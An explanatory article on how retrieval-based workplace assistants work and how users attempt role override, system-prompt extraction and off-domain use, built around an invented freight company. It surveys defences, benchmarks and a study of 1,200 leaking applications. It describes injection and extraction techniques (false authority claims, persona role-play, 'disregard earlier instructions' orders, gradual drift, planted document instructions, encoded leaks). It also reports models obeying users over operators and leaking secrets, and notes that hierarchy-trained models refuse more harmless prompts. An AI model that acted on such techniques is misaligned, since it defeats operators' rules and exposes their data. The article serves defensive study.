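# Role override and hidden-instruction extraction in assistants that answer from private knowledge bases

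## How an assistant answers from a private knowledge base

Many organisations run an assistant that answers questions from their own documents, such as staff handbooks, product manuals and case files. The assistant is an application built around a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. The model's training data does not include, for example, last month's change to the travel policy, so the application first searches the organisation's documents, adds the passages it finds to the user's question, and has the model write an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a Facebook research team in 2020, which wanted to reduce the plausible but false answers that models give on matters outside their training data.

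The operator, the organisation that configures and runs the assistant, places a system prompt before every conversation. This prompt sets the assistant's role, approved subjects and rules, and users do not normally see it. Some users try to replace the role (role override), recover the hidden text (instruction extraction), or use the assistant for subjects the operator never approved (off-domain use). Whether they succeed depends a good deal on how the application assembles the model's input.

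### An invented company and its assistant

Calder Freight, an imaginary haulage company, has about 3,000 employees and 400 contractors. Its personnel department runs an assistant that answers questions about personnel policy. The system prompt defines the assistant's role as a guide to that policy and lists its approved subjects (leave, pay dates, benefits and conduct at work). It also contains a fixed refusal sentence, which refers people to the personnel desk, and a grounding rule, which requires every answer to be based on passages from company documents and to cite them. The department treats all of these instructions as hidden.

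The private knowledge base is the collection of internal documents that the assistant can search. Employees may read the staff handbook and the benefits guides. Contractors may read the contractor guide and the site rules, but not the staff handbook. The same index also contains notes on individual disputes, which only the personnel department may read.

### From sign-in to search

Dana, a route planner on the permanent staff, wants to know how much parental leave she can take and when she has to tell her manager.

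First, Dana signs in with a password and a second proof of identity, and the system issues a signed credential that names her and the groups she belongs to. From then on, the assistant uses Dana's reading rights and has none of its own. Microsoft likewise limits Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant that answers from a firm's emails, chats and files, to what the signed-in user may already open.

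Her question then reaches the gateway, the service between users and the model. The gateway checks the question and her credential against the operator's policy, then either forwards the question with a verified identity attached or returns a refusal. It also keeps a record. The nearest equivalent in Copilot is an "orchestrator", which, according to Microsoft, coordinates safety checks and logs each interaction for audit. Dana's question is plainly about leave, so the gateway forwards it.

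The assistant then runs a search, and most of the work for it was done long before Dana typed anything. When the department loaded its documents, software cut each one into passages, computed an embedding for every passage (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and stored the results. OpenAI's *Text comparison examples* also describes splitting, embedding and storing documents in advance, so that only the question needs embedding when somebody asks it. Passage size is a compromise, because large passages blur the central point, as Mu and colleagues observe, and small ones break up the meaning. If the software cut Calder Freight's handbook in the wrong place, the 18 weeks of leave could end up in one passage and the condition of a year's service in the next, and the search might return only the first.

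The model that produces embeddings has learned to give related texts lists of numbers that lie close together. The lists are long. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for developers, gives 1,536 numbers for the company's smaller embedding model and 3,072 for the larger. To compare a question *q* with a passage *p*, the guide recommends cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one draws them as arrows:

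$$\cos(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. A result of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

In a two-dimensional example, Dana's question is *q* = (4, 3), a passage on notice for parental leave is *a* = (3, 4), and a passage on sick notes is *b* = (5, 12). The arrows have lengths 5, 5 and 13.

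- Parental leave: (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- Sick notes: (4 × 5 + 3 × 12) / (5 × 13) = 56/65 ≈ 0.86

The passage on parental leave ranks first. Without the division, the passage on sick notes would have ranked first, 56 to 24, only because its arrow is longer. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so the top of the fraction alone gives the right order. Many systems then use a second model, called a reranker, to compare the question more closely with the top candidates and choose the final few.

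Question and passage go into this step, and a ranked list of passages comes out. The score measures relatedness and nothing else. A passage can score 0.96 and be out of date, or false, or the work of someone who had no business editing the handbook. It can also be one that Dana has no right to read, and for that there is a permission filter. The ranked passages and Dana's groups go in, and only the passages open to her come out. A note on a colleague's disputed leave claim, very close to her question by the cosine, drops out here. (Some products filter during the search itself. Microsoft, whose Azure AI Search offers this, gives speed as one reason.)

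### From passages to a cited answer

The application now assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. Dana's context contains, in order, the system prompt, two numbered passages from the staff handbook, any earlier turns of the conversation, and her question. If a contractor asked the same question, the model and system prompt would be the same, but the passages would come from the contractor guide, and the assistant would probably tell him that the agency that employs him handles his leave.

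The model generates a draft answer from the context, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, which the model handles as a number. The model computes the probability of each possible next token from all the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

An output check releases the draft, alters it or holds it back. Calder Freight's check confirms that each citation points to a passage the search returned, and looks for parts of the system prompt in the draft. Copilot's check is broader and, according to Microsoft, includes further grounding calls and security, compliance and privacy reviews. Dana finally reads that she can take 18 weeks and must give ten weeks' written notice, with links to the two handbook sections so she can check the answer herself.

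### One sequence of tokens

In the application, Dana's context is a list of messages, each with a role label (system, user or assistant) and a content field. Before generation, software flattens the list into a single sequence and inserts special marker tokens where one message ends and the next begins. The model receives this sequence, not the list. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used programming library, states that "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens".

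The markers are conventions that differ between models. Hugging Face's documentation shows two chat models that different developers tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One uses a pair of markers to open and close the user's messages, and the other uses markers that name the speaker. Each model performs drastically worse with markers it wasn't trained on. Little besides the markers separates the turns of a conversation. If the application leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

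OpenAI's published format for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, marks the start of a message with token 200006 and the end with token 200007. These markers belong to the same vocabulary as the word "leave". The format also ranks the roles, so that the operator's text prevails over the user's when they conflict, but the model has to apply that ranking itself, using what it learned in training. A well-written application will refuse to convert a user's typed imitation of a marker into the real token. That stops the crudest forgery, but a larger problem remains because a model may not rely on the markers to identify who is speaking. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer this largely from how a text sounds. If so, a sentence in the staff handbook that reads like a user's request can carry a user's authority, whatever label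 the application put on it.

There is a more formal version of the point. It concerns embeddings in a second sense, since a language model also turns each token of its input into a list of numbers before it does anything else. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, an unreviewed preprint, start from the observation that trusted and untrusted tokens go through the same conversion. The word "leave" gets the same numbers in the system prompt as in a document that a stranger wrote, and no tag records where it came from. They then ask how well anyone could recover the source of a piece of text from the model's internal numbers alone. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error is

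$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical patterns of numbers to 1 when the patterns never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even a perfect detector gets 5% of cases wrong.

How much this proves is debatable. At the model's first layer the overlap is certain, because instructions and documents share their vocabulary. At deeper layers, where the model has combined each token with its context, Pant and colleagues state the overlap as an assumption, without proof. The assumption seems reasonable, but a sceptic could fairly say that the deeper layers are the interesting part of the question.

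### The contrast with databases

Ordinary databases once had a similar weakness. Suppose Calder Freight's payroll program looks people up by surname. If the program carelessly inserts the user's input into a command in SQL, the language of most databases, someone can type a fragment of SQL instead of a surname and make the database run it. This attack is called SQL injection. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately. The database engine then treats the surname only as a value to look for, whatever characters it contains.

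In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models cannot separate commands from data as a database engine can. In a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prefer instructions over data, or marking the data as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore expects that prompt injection, which means getting a model to act on instructions from someone without the authority to give them, may never have a complete fix. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf.

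*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) agrees that current models lack a built-in way to distinguish instructions from data, but proposes adding one. The design rotates the embedding of every data token by a fixed quarter turn, so that "leave" in a document and "leave" in an instruction enter the model as different numbers. The application has to declare which tokens are data, which Calder Freight's could easily do for its passages. The model still has to learn from training what the rotation means, so it gets a clearer signal but is not guaranteed to act on it. The design is still a research proposal, tried on open models of roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters.

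A more useful step for operators in the meantime is to take decisions away from the model. Pant and colleagues exclude from their result any system in which a mechanism outside the model decides, and David C likewise recommends safeguards that do not depend on a model. Calder Freight's permission filter is one such safeguard. It kept the note on the disputed claim out of Dana's context, so nothing she writes can make the model quote it. The system prompt cannot be protected this way because it has to be in the context to work.

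### Three aims and two channels

Text from outside the operator's control enters the context through the user's messages and the retrieved passages. An attempt made through the user's messages is direct injection, and one made through retrieved passages is indirect injection. Either can be used for any of the three aims.

| Aim | Direct injection (user's messages) | Indirect injection (retrieved document) |
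|---|---|---|
| Role override | An employee declares that the assistant is now her lawyer and asks it to argue her case against the company. | An insurer's brochure in the benefits folder contains a line that tells assistants to act as the insurer's sales agent. |
| Instruction extraction | A contractor asks the assistant to list the rules it works under. | Someone edits a shared form so that answers drawn from it should also include the assistant's instructions. |
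| Off-domain use | An employee asks for help with his daughter's chemistry homework. | A team's page on pensions contains text that tells the assistant to add share tips to its answers. |

Not every cell in the table requires malicious intent. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, counts a user's message as direct injection even when it changes the model's behaviour by accident. The father with the chemistry homework probably doesn't know that he is outside the approved subjects. The cases in the right-hand column usually require someone to have planted the text on purpose, and Dana, who triggers it by asking about her pension, may never see it.

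Sources disagree about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. OWASP treats it as a form of prompt injection that makes a model disregard its safety protocols entirely. Blue41, at the Belgian university KU Leuven, calls jailbreaking a goal and prompt injection a method that can serve it. Ye and colleagues regard jailbreaking in chat as the broader of the two. For an operator, the useful distinction is that a jailbreak targets the safety training the developer gave the model, while the three aims in the table target the operator's rules. Somebody who wants instructions for making a weapon would want them even from a model with no system prompt. The same trick, such as an invented persona, can serve both purposes, but a model that resists one kind of attack may not resist the other. For example, a model with excellent safety training has no reason to refuse harmless chemistry homework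 except a line in Calder Freight's system prompt.

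## How users talk an assistant out of its role

Calder Freight's assistant has to take instructions from Dana to be useful to her. She chooses the question, and she may reasonably choose the answer's length, language and tone. In a role override, a user takes advantage of this by sending what looks like another such instruction, and the model follows it even though it contradicts the operator's instructions.

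### The attempts, and the requests that resemble them

Some users claim authority they lack. For example, a contractor may say that he runs the personnel department, or that IT has asked him to test the assistant, and ask it to lift a restriction just once. The gateway has his verified identity, but the model may have only his claim. Such claims strongly influence models. According to *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), *Control Illusion* (Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that a phrase such as "CEO requires" in a user message influenced models more than the system role did.

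Other users give the model a new persona. For example, an employee asks the assistant to play a lawyer in a short story who has no employer and will talk about anything. The message doesn't mention the operator's rules, but they wouldn't apply to that character. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) call this role hijacking in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*. They also use the term for hypothetical scenarios in which users grant themselves special privileges.

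The bluntest method is to order the assistant to disregard everything earlier. Users sometimes phrase this order as a notice that an update has replaced the old instructions. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the method's success to models' tendency to follow the most recent command.

Users can also draw an assistant out of its role gradually, though this takes more patience. For example, a driver asks his company's assistant about the grievance procedure, then how managers usually react to a grievance, then what a strong one looks like, then for comments on his draft. By the tenth message, the assistant is arguing his case against the company. No single message contains an order to change role, so a check that examines one message at a time may find nothing wrong. The assistant's earlier answers also stay in the context as a kind of precedent for later ones, while the system prompt may lose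 influence as the conversation grows.

A user can ask an assistant to change its tone without overriding its role. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, compares the user's instruction with the operator's. It calls the user's instruction aligned if it has the same constraints, rules or goals, in which case the model should follow it, and misaligned if it opposes the operator's instruction or is unrelated to it. A car-sales assistant should therefore switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it should not become a gardening adviser or explain the equations of fluid flow.

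Whether a request overrides the assistant's role depends on what it would change, and its wording can be a poor guide to that. If Dana asks for an answer "like a friend would give", she wants a warmer tone. If she asks the assistant to help her hide a second job from her manager "like a friend would", she is asking it to abandon its role. Other requests fall in between. Asking the assistant to leave out citations because they clutter the screen sounds like a matter of style, but Calder Freight's system prompt requires them.

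### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace and colleagues argued that the weakness arises because models give text from strangers the same priority as text from the operator. They proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages take priority over user messages, and user messages over third-party text, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to apply it. Most later work builds on their training examples, which come in two main types.

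"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes how to train a model on aligned instructions by splitting a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placing them at different levels of the hierarchy. The model was trained to give the answer it would have given to the whole request, so it learned to combine compatible instructions from several sources.

For misaligned instructions, the target was the answer the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranking instruction. One model wrote system prompts containing rules, such as a ban on legal advice, and then wrote user messages intended to trick another model into breaking them. The researchers could generate answers repeatedly until a separate model confirmed that one obeyed the rule. The target was a refusal when nothing sensible remained to answer, as when the whole message was an order to become a different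 bot. They made an exception for narrow tasks such as translation or summarising, where they held that no instruction in the user's text can be aligned, so a translator should translate the sentence "stop translating" rather than obey it.

The training had two stages. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the target answer more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers, and the training rewards those that score well on a measure derived from human judgements. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of the training data. A model that only received a written explanation of the hierarchy in its system prompt did much worse.

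The trained model followed harmless instructions almost as well as before on most tests, but it refused more often on two sets of harmless prompts designed to trigger refusals: questions about the system prompt, and requests that resemble jailbreaks.

In 2025 and 2026 other groups varied the method. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above developer messages and both above user messages. Laddha and colleagues also list two projects from 2026 that teach the ranking through reinforcement learning. Another common approach is direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which each training example contains a context, a preferred answer and a rejected one. For the short story about the lawyer, the preferred answer would keep to personnel policy and the rejected one would accept the part. Training minimises

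$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

*y_w* is the preferred answer and *y_l* is the rejected one. π₀ is the probability of an answer before training, and π is its probability now. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the difference counts.

Suppose training raises the probability of the preferred answer from 20% to 80% and lowers the probability of the rejected answer from 20% to 5%. (Whole answers have far smaller probabilities in practice, but only the ratios matter.) Each probability has changed by a factor of four, so the bracket equals 2 × log 4, or about 2.77. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.564. It would approach zero only if the gap between the answers grew without limit. Training therefore makes the rejected answer less likely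 but doesn't eliminate it, and in this example it still has a 5% probability.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) applies DPO to two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B. The evaluation uses conflicts that were absent from training and divides each model's score under conflict by its score on the same task without one. A model that obeys the operator 90% of the time without a conflict and 72% of the time with one would get 0.8. The scores are divided because a model that is bad at the task could also have a raw score of 72%.

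*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes controls that test for the opposite error, refusing too much. The method distinguishes five levels of authority, which make ten possible pairs, and its test suite has about 1,750 cases. Some cases contain a conflict between two levels. The controls replace the attacking text with compatible text and keep everything else fixed, so a model that has only learned to refuse will fail them.

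Even with good training data, a model only tends to follow the operator's rules. Calder Freight's rules were not in any training examples, so the model has to generalise from other companies' imaginary rules. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) locates one failure inside the model, which can give too much weight to the user's request even though the operator's has priority. Developers are fairly open about the fact that models don't always follow the rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present OpenAI's suite for measuring how well its models follow the company's published rules, which they call a "north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems.

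### Where a retrieved passage ranks

The hierarchies described so far put the operator above the user. There is less agreement about the passages that the application retrieves.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, gives no authority by default to instructions inside quoted text, file attachments or tool outputs. The rule dates back to the 2024 version, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. It treats such instructions as "information rather than instructions" unless something overrides the default. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, every instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict the model should respect the letter and spirit of the higher one. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Its summary of that revision,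 reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), lists new guidance on memory, personalisation and side effects, but no change to the authority of retrieved text.

Ahmed and colleagues rank the operator first, retrieved passages second and the user third. Passages may supply facts but may not define the assistant's role, set policy for the output or override the operator. Users may ask questions but may not supply facts. This ranking makes sense because a company wants its handbook to prevail over what an employee believes.

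Suppose Dana writes that a colleague told her parental leave is 26 weeks, and she asks for her return date on that basis, with the answer in one sentence. The handbook passage gives 18 weeks. An editor also left an instruction in the passage to reproduce the full section in every answer about leave.

Under OpenAI's ordering, the assistant treats the passage as information, not as instructions. The operator's grounding rule requires the assistant to base its answers on passages, so it calculates from 18 weeks and should tell Dana why. The editor's line is not binding, and the assistant gives Dana her one sentence.

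Under the ordering of Ahmed and colleagues, the assistant also uses 18 weeks, because facts come from the retrieval tier. The editor's line is harder to settle. The framework's list of permissions bars a passage from setting output policy, which would give Dana her sentence. But the framework's system prompt also tells the model to refuse any directive that conflicts with one from a higher tier. Dana is in the lowest tier, so on that wording she gets the whole section. Ahmed and colleagues probably intend the first result, since they describe passages as reference data, but either reading is defensible.

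The trouble comes from using one ranking for two kinds of authority. The handbook should determine how long the leave is, but Dana should decide how the answer is presented. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) similarly distinguishes content supplied for a task from authority delegated to govern it. For example, an operator may tell the assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker, but a document doesn't gain authority just because its text is presented as an official decision. OpenAI's ordering fits an assistant like Calder Freight's better, provided that the system prompt makes the passages the source of facts. If passages outranked users in general, anyone who could edit a page could give the assistant instructions that override its users' requests.

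Current models don't reliably apply either ranking. Laddha and colleagues tested models with a user's instruction that conflicted with one in a tool's output. In one of the modes tested for each model, Qwen3-14B followed the user's instruction 53% of the time and Qwen3.5-2B followed it 79% of the time.

### Tests of operator against user

*IHEval* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 models on conflicts among system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. *Control Illusion* tests six models on conflicts between system prompts and user messages. Laddha and colleagues report that models in both studies often failed to put higher-ranked instructions first. These models are now old, and McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer have newer figures.

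One benchmark has 499 scenarios in which a user's request conflicts with a rule in the system prompt. The rules concern format, permitted subjects, accuracy, disclosure and tool use. The model passes a scenario if it follows the rule. The researchers ran 32 model configurations five times each and gave every category of rule equal weight. Average compliance was 84.6%, compared with 96.6% on control scenarios without a conflict, so most of the failures come from the conflict rather than general incompetence.

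They also varied how firmly the system prompt stated each rule. The first version stated it plainly. The second added clauses to strengthen it, including an instruction to ignore override attempts. The third also prescribed the exact refusal, and a model passed only if it kept the rule and gave that refusal. The last three columns of the table cover only direct requests on a shared set of 99 scenarios, so they don't average to the first column.

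| Model | All operator–user conflicts | Plain rule | Strengthened rule | Rule with set refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.5% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
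| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

Adding a few clauses raised average compliance by 15 percentage points, a large gain for a change that takes an operator ten minutes. The last column is relevant to Calder Freight, whose system prompt contains a fixed refusal sentence. DeepSeek's drop to 41.1% may reflect refusals in its own words rather than more violations of the underlying rules. Such refusals would only inconvenience operators whose software looks for the fixed sentence.

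Indirect requests, where a user asks for something ordinary that happens to require breaking the rule, were slightly harder on average than direct challenges (83.1% against 85.8%). For Grok 4.20 the difference was ten points. This is some reason to worry about personas and gradual change, which also avoid open confrontation. The benchmark doesn't test gradual change because each scenario has a single user turn. McCauley and colleagues explain that a fair test over many turns would first have to specify how a user may legitimately update instructions, and that longer conversations also change the difficulty of the task.

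Laddha and colleagues tried to find out why models follow a user's instructions over the operator's. A system prompt differs from a user's message in its position (it comes first), its role marker and its label as policy, and most earlier tests changed all of these together. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 followed the researchers' guide to write 1,080 scenarios, each with up to five incompatible instructions, such as five ways of capitalising a field name. The researchers reviewed every batch, kept the wording fixed and varied only how each instruction reached the model. Code, not another model, scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters).

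Putting an instruction in the system role often fails to give it priority. In every Qwen model tested, the operator's instruction lost most conflicts with a later one. Qwen3-14B followed the operator's instruction only 6% of the time, or 17% when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. gpt-oss did favour the operator when it acted at all, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to give operator instructions priority. But in tool-calling and file-writing tasks, every model tested, including gpt-oss, followed the same policy text less often when it was a real system (or developer) message than when it was a labelled user message in the same position.

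The order of conflicting instructions affected which one models followed, and operators can use this. When both instructions were in the same message, models usually followed the first. Within the system message, they followed the second only 11% to 36% of the time. When the instructions were in separate messages, models often followed the later one, which fits the success of orders to disregard earlier rules. By the researchers' keyword count, at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged.

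These figures look hard to reconcile with the compliance rates above 90% in the other benchmark. The models must account for part of the difference, since Laddha and colleagues tested no closed ones. The wording probably matters too. Laddha and colleagues use conflicting instructions of equal standing, none marked as a prohibition. The system prompts of McCauley and colleagues forbid or restrict something, and the strengthened versions include warnings about attempts to override them. A system prompt that merely describes the assistant as a guide to personnel policy is closer to the instructions Laddha and colleagues used.

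### Separating instructions from data inside the model

Some researchers try to mark the difference between instructions and data in the model's input, instead of teaching the model to rank whole messages. In StruQ, a structured query design published by Chen and colleagues in 2024, the application uses special delimiters to put instructions and data in separate channels, and the model is trained to ignore any instruction in the data channel. A second approach marks the source of each token in its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. Instructional segment embeddings add a second list of numbers for the source, whereas the ASIDE design of Zverev and colleagues rotates the token's embedding.

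All of these require retraining the model, which most companies that rent one through an interface cannot do. Ahmed and colleagues also note that delimiters work only to the extent that the model treats them as boundaries. Training may also teach the model to rely on the wrong cue. Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Laddha and colleagues, showed that trained role separation can depend on how close a text is to the start of the input. Such a model could pass a test with the system prompt at the top and fail once the application changes the layout.

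Separating instructions from data can also make an assistant less useful. Wallace and colleagues object that StruQ trains a model to ignore every instruction in the user's input. That works for a translation service but not for a conversation, because Dana couldn't ask for a shorter answer. Calder Freight could avoid this by treating only its passages as data, but then the separation wouldn't prevent role override by users, whose messages have to count as instructions.

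Operators who cannot retrain a model can still write the distinction into the context. Ahmed and colleagues label each piece of text by origin and explain the labels in the system prompt, but they concede that a role-hijacking message can tell the model to ignore the tiers these labels mark. The evidence on written rankings is mixed. Laddha and colleagues tagged instructions with numbered priorities and told models that the lower number wins. Qwen3.5-27B obeyed in 94% of replies with its reasoning off, but for each model tested, the data ruled out a success rate of 95% among usable replies, even with only two tiers. Another simple measure is to repeat the system prompt after the user's message. Ahmed and colleagues call the improvement modest, and the input format of Qwen 3.5 rejects a system message anywhere but at the start.

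### Whether more capable models resist better

Switching to a better model may not solve the problem. Ahmed and colleagues cite an early study by Branch and colleagues in which larger models were no more robust than smaller ones, although they were generally better at following instructions. In Ahmed and colleagues' own tests of GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, an average of 71.4% of attacks succeeded when the models had no defence. All three models were several generations old by the time the paper appeared, so that figure is a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against a current model.

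The newer evidence on the effect of size alone still supports Branch and colleagues. In McCauley and colleagues' benchmark, Gemma 4 31B complied in 95.6% of operator–user conflicts and Qwen 3 235B in 60.4%, though the Gemma model has less than a seventh as many parameters. Within the Qwen 3 family, with reasoning off, the largest model was better than the smallest at applying a stated ranking of instructions but no more inclined to assume one. Laddha and colleagues found that the smallest model followed declared priorities in 51% of replies and the largest in 70%. The smallest followed the operator's opening instruction in 9% of conflicts and the largest in 6%.

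Newer models from some leading developers are better at resisting users' attempts to override their role. GPT 5.2 scored 90.8% on operator–user conflicts and GPT 5.4 scored 98.3%. Closed models averaged 88.7% and open-weight ones 78.6%. Training specifically for these conflicts probably explains more of the differences than general ability does, but developers publish too little about their training to settle the question. A high score against users does not guarantee a high score against instructions in documents. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users but 61.2% when the conflicting instruction came from a tool's output. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, so the GPT scores here are not for its newest model.

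An assistant that scores 98.3% may still fail when a user keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 40 attempts would be 1 − 0.983⁴⁰, or about 50%. Real attempts are not independent. Someone who repeats the same failed request may never succeed, while an attacker who changes the request after each refusal could need far fewer than 40 attempts.

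## How hidden instructions leak, and how they are protected

A user who cannot make an assistant break its rules may still get it to reveal them. A leak is harder to repair than a broken rule, because the operator can end a conversation that has gone wrong but cannot take back a copied system prompt. Leaks are also hard to prevent, because the assistant has good reasons to talk about its instructions. For example, when a new employee asks Calder Freight's assistant what it can help with, a useful answer would largely repeat the list of approved subjects in the system prompt.

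### Copies, paraphrases and pieces

Suppose the system prompt contains the rule "Refer questions about individual disputes to the personnel desk." If a contractor gets the assistant to print that sentence, the leak is verbatim. If the assistant tells him "I send anyone with a complaint of their own to HR", it has leaked the rule in paraphrase. In a piecemeal leak, he asks about one subject after another, notes which questions the assistant refuses to answer, and works out the rule from twenty replies that each look harmless.

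A competitor who wants to copy a commercial assistant probably needs the exact wording of its hidden instructions, which may have taken weeks of testing, while someone who wants to get round a rule needs only its substance. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study requests that make a model disclose the text of its prompt. They treat reconstructing a prompt from an application's ordinary behaviour as a separate attack, called prompt stealing.

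Some extraction requests ask openly for the instructions. Others present the disclosure as a routine job, such as translating or continuing the earlier text, or ask for the answer in a code that a filter won't recognise. A few contain strings that a program has optimised against an open-weight model. Many don't tell the model to disregard anything, so they look unlike attempts at role override. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DataSentinel, a prompt-injection detector, flagged only 38.3% of extraction requests.

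### How researchers score a leak

The simplest measure is text overlap, such as the share of the rule's words that appear in the answer in the same order. The verbatim leak scores nine out of nine. The paraphrase shares only the word "to" with the rule, so it scores one out of nine, or 11%, although the contractor has learned the same thing. Calder Freight's output check, which searches each draft for parts of the system prompt, has the same weakness. A leak in Polish or Morse code would score close to zero. When Yang and colleagues tested requests for encoded answers, they had another model decode each answer before scoring it.

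Embedding similarity compares the meaning of the answer with that of the system prompt, much as the search step compares questions with passages, so it can detect a paraphrased leak. But it measures only how related the two texts are, so a refusal that describes what the assistant may not discuss can also score high. Two of the three models in Yang and colleagues' main tests often explained their refusals this way, and their similarity scores rose even though very little had leaked.

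Another option is to show a language model the original prompt and the suspect answer and ask it to rate, from 1 to 10, how accurately the answer reproduces the prompt. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for this. This method handles paraphrase better than a word count does, and it can discount a refusal's general resemblance to the rules. But the scores are imprecise. A 6 does not mean that 60% of the text leaked, and a different model might have given the same answer a 5.

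A tester who applies any of these measures to one reply at a time will miss a leak spread across several replies. The tester has to join the replies before scoring them, and an operator who wants to catch such a leak in progress has to monitor the whole session at the gateway.

None of the three measures reflects how much harm a leak does. If a 600-word system prompt includes one password, an answer containing only that password has an overlap of less than 1%, yet it reveals the most damaging part of the prompt. To measure how useful a leak is, a tester would give the extracted text to an attacker and see whether it helps them, for example, to clone the application or get past its rules. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't measure this and leave it to later work.

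### A survey of 1,200 applications

Outsiders who test somebody else's application have a more basic problem, because they don't have the original instructions to compare the answer with, and a model asked for its instructions may invent some. Yang and colleagues faced this problem when they tested 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six commercial platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

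They collected extraction requests from open-source security communities and sent each one to each application ten times. Where a developer had left contact details, they asked whether the output was the real system prompt. Otherwise, they checked whether at least seven of the ten replies contained the same suspected instructions. If so, two researchers read the logs separately, and the case counted as a leak only if both agreed. An invented prompt would probably change from one reply to the next, so consistency is evidence of a real leak, but a model could also invent the same plausible rules every time, particularly for an application with a simple and obvious role.

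Leak rates ranged from 81.0% on the best platform to 93.5% on the worst. Yang and colleagues anonymised the platforms, so an operator cannot use the figures to choose between them. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89%) leaked. An application counted as safe only if it withstood every request in the collection, so the 89% is a poor guide to how often a single request succeeds. The sample also consists of applications that anyone can open. Users of Calder Freight's assistant have to sign in, and an employee who knows that the gateway logs his name may be less inclined to try forty requests in a row.

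Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked. Some revealed rather more:

| Content of the leaked prompt | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow details, such as the names and parameters of tools | 5.1% | 54 |
| Knowledge-base content, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developers' personal details | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets, such as keys to paid services | 1.6% | 17 |
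| Internal rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% | 9 |

The access secrets are few but serious. The developer of one popular travel planner had pasted the key to a mapping service into the system prompt so that the model could request routes. Anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the service at the developer's expense. The developer cancelled the key after Yang and colleagues reported the leak. The researchers wrote to 368 developers in all, many of whom were surprised that users could extract the prompt.

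### What the written prohibitions show

About 52% of the leaking applications had a system prompt that forbade the model to disclose it. Yang and colleagues conclude that such prohibitions offer limited protection. But this figure alone cannot show how much a prohibition helps, because it covers only the applications that leaked. One would also need to know how many of the 136 applications that did not leak had a prohibition.

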